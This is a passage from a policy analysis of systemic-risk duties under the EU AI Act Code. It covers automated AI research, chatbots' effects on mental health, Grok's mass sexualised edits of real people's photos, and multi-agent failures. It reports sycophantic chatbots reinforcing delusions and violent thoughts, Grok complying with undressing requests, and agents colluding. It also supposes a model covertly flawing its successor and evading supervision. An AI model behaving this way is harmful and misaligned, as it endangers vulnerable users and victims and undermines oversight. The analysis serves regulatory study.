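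A few days later, in an amended stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic said it based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

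Anthropic's reasoning is close to what the Code requires. Under Recital (g), signatories should extrapolate research trends when they identify risks, and Article 3(65) of the Act includes harm that is "reasonably foreseeable". A company that waited to measure the full effect of automated research before identifying it as a risk would apply a stricter standard than either text. But the threshold comes from Anthropic's own policy, and a risk that meets it is not necessarily systemic under the Act.

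### Automated research as a candidate

Automated research has a strong case under the specificity test. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025, so AI's contribution appears to have grown as models improved. One would expect this if the risk were specific to the most advanced capabilities. The evidence is indirect because METR compared periods, not models. A signatory could learn more by giving the same research projects to its newest model and to the best publicly downloadable model, then comparing how much time each saves.

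It is less clear whether the impact can spread along the value chain. The research takes place inside the developer, whose customers may never use the model that does it. Harm would reach them through later models. If a model doing AI research introduced a hidden flaw into its successor, every business that built on the successor could inherit the flaw. The acceleration itself is more likely to spread between competitors, who copy each other's methods or hurry to keep up. Anthropic's reason for the redactions implies that rivals could benefit from copying its methods. But rivals are not part of the value chain that runs from a developer to its customers, so a company could argue that such spread does not count.

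The third draft called for signatories to consider notifying the AI Office if they made significant internal use of a very capable model that they did not intend to sell in the EU, or used one only to develop another model. The final Code defines "use" to include a signatory's own use, and Article 55 of the AI Act covers risks from a model's development. A provider therefore cannot ignore automated research merely because it takes place in-house, at least once the model is subject to the Act.

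The two candidates also differ in their contributing characteristics. The judgements in this table are rough, and a company with data on its own model might reach different ones.

| Characteristic | Large-scale discrimination | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | Unclear: better models may make fewer errors but infer more about people | Yes: better models can do more of the research |
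| Reach-dependent | Yes: more users means more biased decisions | Hardly: a developer can speed up its own work without any customers |
| High velocity | Usually not: the harm builds up over many decisions | Probably: each improvement can bring the next one forward |
| Compounding or cascading | Partly: losing a job can lead to losing a home | Yes: faster progress can bring dangerous cyber or biological capabilities sooner |
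| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Partly: courts can compensate victims, but many never learn what happened | Probably: a developer can withdraw a model but cannot undo a discovery |
| Asymmetric impact | Yes: one model can affect applicants at thousands of firms | Yes: a few developers can change the pace of the whole field |

Automated AI research shows speed, cascading effects and irreversibility more clearly than discrimination does. But the drafters knew in December 2024 that discrimination was neither sudden nor always irreversible, and they still listed it, so they evidently did not require a risk to have every characteristic.

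*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If assessability were still a criterion, automated research might look like a weaker candidate just as it became more dangerous. Without that criterion, a company that can't measure these capabilities well has a reason to widen its safety margin but no grounds for dropping the risk.

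### What an existing heading leaves out

A clear advantage of merging automated research into loss of control is that signatories must examine automated research before deciding it is irrelevant to them, since all of them must assess loss of control. By contrast, a company that rejects discrimination as a candidate risk has no further duty under the Code to analyse it.

The disadvantage is that the Code requires signatories to examine automated research only as a way of losing control. A signatory's scenarios might cover a model that secretly alters its successor but leave out an obedient model that lets the company release products faster than anyone can test them. The Code also requires capability tiers for each specified risk, and a company could define all its tiers for loss of control by how well a model evades supervision. It would then never have to decide how much acceleration is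 too much, or forecast when it might reach that point.

A signatory could still identify the wider effects of automated research as an unlisted risk. But it might easily assume that it had already dealt with the subject, and nothing in the examples in Appendix 1.1 would prompt it to reconsider, because they do not mention AI research. The examples do include discrimination, so a signatory has to consider discrimination as a whole, but may then reject it. The only compulsory part falls under harmful manipulation, which is described as covering "exploitation based on protected characteristics". That would include a model that targets elderly people with a scam but not one that refuses them loans.

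Anthropic's reports show the value of a separate heading. The company discusses automated research in its own section, which has allowed METR to examine that argument specifically. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the section in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then examined the August edition. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A report that covered only loss of control could have reached the same conclusion about catastrophic risk without raising the question of acceleration.

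## Chatbots and users' mental health

"Public mental health" is among the Code's example risks, so every signatory must consider whether its model could damage users' mental health on a large scale. The main concerns are that users become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and that chatbots reinforce users' delusions or respond badly to people thinking about suicide. Journalists often call the delusions "AI psychosis", although *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that this is not a recognised diagnosis and that most cases involve delusions without other psychotic symptoms.

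### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months before the Code was published, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, making it more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with and please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday staff began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

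OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, each of which looked beneficial by itself. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The usual tests gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users.

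The update changed one of the model's propensities for a very large number of people within two days, without any obvious gain in capability. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a signatory must now update its Model Report if it has reason to believe its case for releasing the model no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's propensities. If it made the change deliberately, it must also repeat the full risk assessment before releasing the new version. But a company can do this only if it notices that the model's behaviour has changed, and OpenAI's tests had missed the change. The Code's non-exhaustive list of propensities doesn't mention sycophancy.

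### How many users are in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how many users show signs of distress or attachment in a given week:

- 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.15% show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

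With 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added up.

OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to count. If 300 of every million users are in crisis, a detector that finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag 270 people correctly and about 500 by mistake. The estimate would be 0.077%, more than double the true share of 0.03%.

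Even a perfect count of users in distress would not measure how many ChatGPT has harmed. Many of them would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have called a helpline because the chatbot suggested it. The count could also miss people who have become dependent on ChatGPT but never write anything that reveals it. To estimate the harm, researchers need to know how similar people fare with a different chatbot, or with none.

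### Whether chatbots cause the harm

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large randomised trials of chatbot use, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. The trial also had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

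The best evidence on attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which included showing more simulated emotion and interest in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks of short conversations every weekday. The relationship-seeking versions increased people's sadness at parting from the chatbot by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and increased their wish for AI companionship in future.

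Yet relationship-seeking chatbots had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional.

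Studies of real users over a longer period are less reassuring, but they are worse at separating cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up intense use reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The statistical effects were small. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends first and then turned to the app.

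Other trials have found little effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

These trials are also far too small to rule out rare but severe harm. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial with 2,028 participants would include only one or two of them.

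Research on delusions relies mostly on individual cases. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and the chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users expressed them. Because the researchers looked for people who felt harmed, these figures don't show how common such conversations are among chatbot users in general.

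*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes two competing explanations for delusions in chatbot users. The chatbot and user may reinforce each other's false beliefs, or the user's delusions may have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that mutual reinforcement is at least possible. In the model, even a chatbot that states only facts can mislead a rational user by choosing those that support the user's suspicion.

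Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that their employer is spying on them. The chatbot mentions five true facts, each twice as likely if the suspicion is correct, and leaves out all the facts against it. If the user treats the five facts as a fair sample, the odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of about 78%.

There is fairly good evidence that a chatbot's design can increase users' attachment to it, but much weaker evidence that chatbots damage the average user's mental health. Serious harm to a vulnerable minority is plausible, but nobody knows how common it is.

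### The lawsuits

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The following month, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages (Kanchwala,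 *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards. It also called for rules that apply to the whole industry.

The states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). To win, they don't have to show that only an advanced model could have caused the harm.

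The allegations are unproven, but a signatory can't wait for a verdict before acting on such cases. If it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to a death, it must report this to the AI Office within 10 days of becoming aware of the model's involvement. For serious harm to someone's mental health, the limit is 15 days. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report a case while defending itself in court.

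### Reach as a ground for recognising the risk

The strongest reason to consider mental health a systemic risk is the number of people who use chatbots. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning and a chatbot makes matters worse for 1% of them, an app with one million weekly users would harm 15 people a week. ChatGPT, with 800 million, would harm 12,000, even if both used the same model.

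Under Article 3(65), a risk can have a significant impact on the Union market because of reach, among other grounds. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU's technology commissioner, argues that once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its systemic risks are inherently significant because of its reach or its effects, and need no further test of severity. This is too broad, since even a very popular model can have trivial faults. But the argument works well for mental health, where a rare failure can still affect thousands of people. The costs of treatment and lost work could count as market impact even if the term is read narrowly as economic.

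The harm can also spread along the value chain, because other companies build companion and therapy apps on general-purpose models. But general chatbots probably reach more people. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, a third of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of those, 68% had used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used dedicated companion apps.

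The risk also has several contributing characteristics. The GPT-4o update shows that it can arise quickly, although dependence may take months to develop. The update's impact was also asymmetric, since one company's training decision affected hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI could reverse the update in a day, but some harms, such as suicide, are irreversible. Cascading effects are less obvious, because one user's delusion doesn't usually trigger another's.

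Reach may be enough to bring these harms under the Digital Services Act, but it does not satisfy the AI Act's specificity test.

### Whether the risk is specific to advanced models

If the most advanced models were especially dangerous, one would expect them to reinforce delusions more than weaker ones. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, tested this by replaying 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions. Each model had to reply at various points in the conversations, and another model judged the replies. This table gives the share of replies that showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief:

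| Model | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |

A model's size, release date and whether it reasons before answering do not reliably predict its results. GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor, while GPT-5.4 did much better. Google's larger model did worse than its smaller one. Weaker models are more dangerous in some respects. The small model Qwen3.5-9B discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5.0% of relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

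Training can also change this behaviour substantially in a short time. In OpenAI's own tests of difficult mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of cases, up from 27% for the version from two months earlier. The trial on attachment by Kirk and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because it used Llama-3.1-70B, a freely downloadable model far smaller than the most advanced ones. If people can already become attached to such a model, the risk fails the specificity test on the exclusive reading.

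The counterargument is that advanced models can remember more, adapt better to each person and persuade more effectively. A model that loses track of a conversation after a few pages can hardly help someone build an elaborate delusion over thousands of messages. Conversation length does seem to matter. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversations, a model failed to discourage self-harm in suicidal users 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

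Many ordinary models can now handle long conversations, and the evidence on memory is mixed. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot that remembered their earlier sessions, which had little effect on most outcomes. But the sessions lasted only five to ten minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot for hours every day.

Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. *DelusionEval* measures how models tend to behave after safety training, not how much harm a model could do if a developer trained it to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible. A very capable model might be far better at this than a weak one, even if its normal version is safer. This distinction matters under the Code because a signatory's Model Report must compare each systemic risk with safeguards in place and with the model "fully elicited",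 meaning tested for the most it can do.

A signatory could investigate by instructing its newest model and an older, downloadable one to build attachment in users, then comparing their effects in a closely supervised trial. If the newest model made twice as many people dependent as the older one did, there would be a good case that the risk is specific on the increase reading. No published study has made this comparison convincingly, so specificity remains unproven. The Code's precautionary principle is a reason to make the comparison before rejecting the risk.

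Some people involved in EU lawmaking assume that the duty already covers mental health. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, told Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* that the Act's risk assessments specifically address mental health, and that chatbots such as ChatGPT come under the systemic-risk duties. *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, is more cautious and states only that systemic risks "may include" risks to public mental health. This wording seems more accurate, given the doubts about specificity.

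### Treating it as harmful manipulation

A company could avoid the specificity test by treating mental health as part of harmful manipulation, which it must assess anyway. The Code's description of that risk includes persuasion and personalised targeting, "particularly through multi-turn interactions". A chatbot that persuades a user over several weeks that their family is plotting against them seems to fit this description.

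However, the Code also describes the distortion of beliefs or behaviour as "strategic" and aimed at large populations or powerful people. That description fits a propaganda campaign much better than a chatbot that agrees with each user's existing beliefs. The GPT-4o update was dangerous whether or not anyone at OpenAI wanted users to become deluded. If the states could prove their claim that OpenAI deliberately built trust to keep people engaged, "strategic" would be easier to apply, but a signatory has to assess risks before anyone proves such a claim.

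The AI Act's ban on systems that exploit vulnerabilities is broader in this respect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting a vulnerable person's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot could therefore break this rule even if its provider intended no harm. But the ban applies to finished systems and covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note in a briefing for the European Parliament that the EU has no law specifically on AI companions.

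The harmful manipulation category also excludes harms that don't involve persuasion. A chatbot that fails to direct a suicidal person to help hasn't manipulated anyone, and neither has one that is always kind and available, even if a lonely user gradually stops seeing friends. A signatory that tested only for manipulation might measure how well its model changes people's political opinions but never check whether daily users become more isolated.

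## Sexualised images made with Grok

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had xAI's chatbot Grok turn photographs of real people, mostly women but also children, into sexualised images. The best estimates put the number of images in the millions. The Code already named child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent among its example risks, and xAI had signed the Safety and Security chapter about five months earlier. The case tests what happens when a company must consider a named example but may decide that it isn't systemic.

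### How the images spread

xAI had some warning. In August 2025 it gave its image and video generator a "spicy" mode, and PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) described widespread concern about the tool's lack of guardrails. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* reports that some xAI workers had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

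On X, users can mention Grok in a reply to someone else's post, and the chatbot answers publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group, describes users asking it to undress people in photographs, for instance by putting them in bikinis. These requests escalated throughout December. On 29 December, xAI launched a feature for editing uploaded pictures. Requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, according to an analysis cited in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

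Grok complied with short, plain requests, so users did not have to trick it. In AI Forensics' sample, 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, and 83% of the people making requests appeared to be male.

### How many images there were

Three organisations estimated the scale from samples of Grok's public images on X:

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Result |
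|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who appeared to be minors, in any clothing |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit | 11 days from 29 December | 20,000 out of about 4.6 million | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million; about 23,000 of those showed children |
| The New York Times | Nine days | A sample from more than 4 million | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |

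The newspaper's figure, reported by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, is lower partly because it covers only women. According to Heise's *Analyses*, it also rests on a conservative interpretation of the results. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample. The Center then applied their share of the sample to the total number of images. The sample is so large that chance hardly affects the result. The definition of "sexualised" and the accuracy of the AI that helped to sort the images matter much more.

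The estimate for children is less certain. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* gives the share as 0.5%, or about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the estimate of 23,000 off by about a fifth in either direction. Software and reviewers can also misjudge a person's age, and not every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material.

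The Center did not check whether the people in the pictures had consented. Some users may have edited photographs of themselves, but widespread consent seems unlikely because nearly all requests were replies to someone else's post. Even if 90% of the sexualised images had been consensual, about 300,000 would have been non-consensual.

### How xAI and the regulators responded

At first xAI made no public statement. News reports quoted Grok's apology for an image of two young girls, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that a user had asked the chatbot to write it. On 3 January Elon Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

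X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, so X had started charging for the capability without removing it. In mid-January, X banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes, added technical barriers and blocked the feature in places where it was illegal.

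These measures worked on X but not elsewhere. The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to less than 10% by 13–14 January. The separate Grok app still undressed real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In May xAI published *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), a policy that prohibits sharing such images and explains how victims can have them removed. A month later the magazine Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Clubic also cites a stock-market filing in which SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

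Authorities in several countries acted within two weeks of the peak. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and California's attorney general began an inquiry. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act and called it a matter of the "highest priority", according to a University of Oxford commentary. In September a survivor of child abuse sued xAI in California, alleging that Grok had used real images of her abuse to generate new ones (OECD, *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2026).

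The European Commission first ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January 2026, it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Among other things, the Commission is examining whether X carried out a specific risk assessment before the rollout (The Paypers, *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*).

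More than ten months later, the Commission had not reached a decision. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The reports did discuss generative AI in general as a source of risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. This seems right for the version that replies to posts on X, but is harder to argue for Grok's own website and app, which AI Forensics in January considered outside the Act.

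### What xAI's framework covered

xAI's published framework did not mention sexualised images before, during or after these events.

In the August 2025 edition, xAI (2025) discussed two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use, it focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. xAI (2025) updated the document on 30 December, the day after launching the editing feature. The update kept the two categories and adopted California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which counts deaths, serious injuries and damage "arising from a single incident". Millions of separate images that each harm one person do not fit that definition, however large the total harm.

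In the December edition, xAI also presented Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage, because the company could monitor public conversations and respond rapidly to the kinds of risk the framework covered. The abuse was public, but X took about two weeks after the feature's launch to prohibit the edits. This suggests that monitoring is of little use unless the company has decided in advance what to look for.

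The June 2026 edition follows the Code much more closely. xAI (2026) names all four specified risks and describes how xAI compiles risks, analyses their characteristics and identifies the systemic ones. It includes fundamental rights among the interests that could be harmed, and adds that xAI "may identify and assess other risks". It still doesn't mention intimate images or child abuse material. However, xAI may now run new evaluations if the way it integrates a model into its own systems materially increases risk. If xAI had applied such a rule in December 2025, the editing feature on X would have been an obvious reason to use it.

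Despite this silence, xAI may have considered intimate images as a candidate risk and rejected them. The public would not know, because findings about a particular model belong in the confidential Model Report. AI Forensics slightly overstates the Code's requirement when it writes that xAI had committed to "identify" such risks. The Code only requires signatories to draw on the examples when they compile candidate risks.

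### The images as a candidate risk

Most of the Code's contributing characteristics are clearly present. The harm developed within days, faster than X, xAI or any regulator responded. It grew with reach, because every user of X could make a request and every image could appear below the victim's post. It was highly asymmetric, because one person could humiliate dozens of others by typing a few words for each, at first without paying. It is also hard to reverse, since victims cannot retrieve every copy of an image, and the European Union refers to "serious lasting psychological" harm in its 2026 amendments to the AI Act. Only cascading is doubtful, because users copied each other's requests but this was not quite a chain reaction of separate harms.

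Market impact, one of the three essential characteristics, is easy to show, at least on the broad reading. The harm can also spread along the value chain. The chain was unusually short in this case because X and xAI have the same owner, but any company that built an image app on the same permissive model could have had the same problem.

The specificity test is the obstacle, because people were making sexual deepfakes long before Grok could edit photographs, and many of the tools are small. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They conclude that most of the harm sits on small, often offshore sites, and they want the law to cover the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their headline figure, that one in six women members is "depicted in or associated with" such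 material, does not count only women shown in manipulated images. They found live manipulated images of eight members, and many of the others appeared on pages that linked a member's portrait to an undressing app. Those pages are still good evidence that abusers do not need one of the most advanced models.

Some ordinary image models may have been trained on illegal material. In 2023, researchers found at least 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in a public dataset used to build popular image generators, according to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026).

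The risk therefore fails the specificity test on the exclusive reading. On the increase reading, a signatory would have to show that the most advanced models make the harm markedly worse, which they may do by following instructions more reliably and preserving a person's face better. A company could check this by giving its own model and a downloadable one the same photographs of consenting adults, having both change the clothing as a harmless substitute for nudity, and asking reviewers which results they would take for real. If reviewers took 90% of one model's images for real and 85% of the other's, the difference in capability would explain little of the harm. Realistic video with a person's own voice might show a larger gap, and a signatory could treat that as a separate, narrower candidate risk.

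It is also unclear which model to test. If xAI's image generator is separate from the language model behind Grok, it may be too small to count as a systemic-risk model on its own. xAI would still have to consider the two models together.

### The platform made the difference

The size of the harm depended much more on how xAI and X offered the tool than on what the model could do. If one in 1,000 people with access to an undressing tool made one image a week with it, a website with 100,000 visitors would produce 100 images a week. The same model on a platform with 500 million users, roughly the size that AI Forensics gives for X, would produce 500,000.

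The fall in minimal-clothing images in January supports this explanation. Grok had presumably not become less capable in two weeks, and the explicit pictures on its website confirm that it could still make such images. The changes were in who could use the feature on X and which requests it accepted.

Undressing apps had already put a simple interface on older models, so people without technical skills could make such images before Grok. This weakens a possible argument for the increase reading, that Grok lowered the barrier for these people much as the Code describes AI lowering barriers for attackers. Grok's addition was to place the interface under the victim's photograph, in front of the victim's followers. That gave xAI good reason to examine the integration, but it does not make the risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

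AI Forensics suggests that Grok's reach through X could justify placing it in the systemic-risk class, but the specificity test would still apply to each risk.

### The new prohibition

The EU avoided this test by banning such systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not contain the ban. The Council of member states added one in March 2026, and the European Parliament included an equivalent in its own position. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

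In the official text, the European Union added two practices to the prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

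- The system's purpose is to make such material.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, called this an "outright ban" on undressing apps. It does ban apps built for that purpose, but in effect it requires general tools such as Grok to install and maintain safeguards, including correcting misuse that users report. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

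The ban applies regardless of capability, reach or market impact, so a small app on an old model can break it as easily as Grok can. But it would not have covered all the images made on X, because Recital 12 excludes partly nude pictures of adults that reveal no intimate parts, and many of the edits put women in bikinis. AI Forensics had warned against such narrow definitions in January, citing images that remove a Muslim woman's hijab as another kind they would miss. An unknown but probably large share of the estimated millions of images would therefore remain outside point (ba).

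Enforcement is also uneven. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include Grok. National authorities are responsible for supervising most small undressing apps. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)). A private person who runs a downloaded model at home is generally not a "deployer" under the Act, so criminal law has to deal with that conduct. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

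### A failed duty or the wrong law?

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new prohibition when it could have enforced the Digital Services Act more vigorously. This is persuasive in X's case, because that law already covered these harms without a specificity test and X still left Grok out of its reports. A broader definition of systemic risk would not have helped if the company had excluded the product again. But the new ban also applies to the small sites that Shultz and colleagues describe, which are exempt from the Digital Services Act's duties to assess risks.

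A prohibition also suits this harm better than the Code's open-ended duty. Once legislators know that a practice is wrong, they gain little by asking each developer to judge whether it is a systemic risk. But prohibitions can come late, and this one took effect 11 months after the requests peaked. The Commission did not mention undressing apps when it proposed its amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, although such apps had existed for some time.

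The open-ended duty was meant to help earlier, but it led to no visible precaution at xAI. This doesn't prove that xAI broke its commitments, because it could have considered the risk and rejected it in good faith under the specificity test. In January 2026, AI Forensics urged the AI Office to investigate xAI's compliance with the Code, seven months before the Commission could enforce the duties behind it. The AI Office can now ask xAI for the key decisions behind its risk assessment, which should show whether xAI ever considered intimate images as a candidate risk.

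## Failures that spread between AI agents

In the Grok case, one owner controlled both the model and the platform. Harm can also arise when AI agents belonging to different companies interact, even if each works well by itself. Agents increasingly read each other's messages, code and documents, so one agent can build on another's error. Agents that run on the same model may also all make the same error at once.

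The Code covers failures that spread between AI agents only indirectly. Samwald and colleagues list "colluding" with other AI systems, miscoordination or conflict with them, and interactions with other models as possible sources of systemic risk. But neither the example risks nor the specified risks include failures among agents. The second draft mentioned single points of failure that arise when many businesses rely on a few models, but the final lists omit them.

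Connected agents are still uncommon, so most evidence about failures that spread between them comes from experiments. In mid-2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), found that organisations often had several agents but rarely linked them on purpose. The main exception was programming, where one agent hands subtasks to others. *The CASE Framework* (2026) collected 62 documented failures of AI agents from 2023 to July 2026, and placed only seven mainly in the category that includes coordination between agents.

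### How agents fail together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by what the agents are trying to achieve. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when two shops' pricing agents keep prices high.

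In one experiment, researchers trained one driving model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in two.

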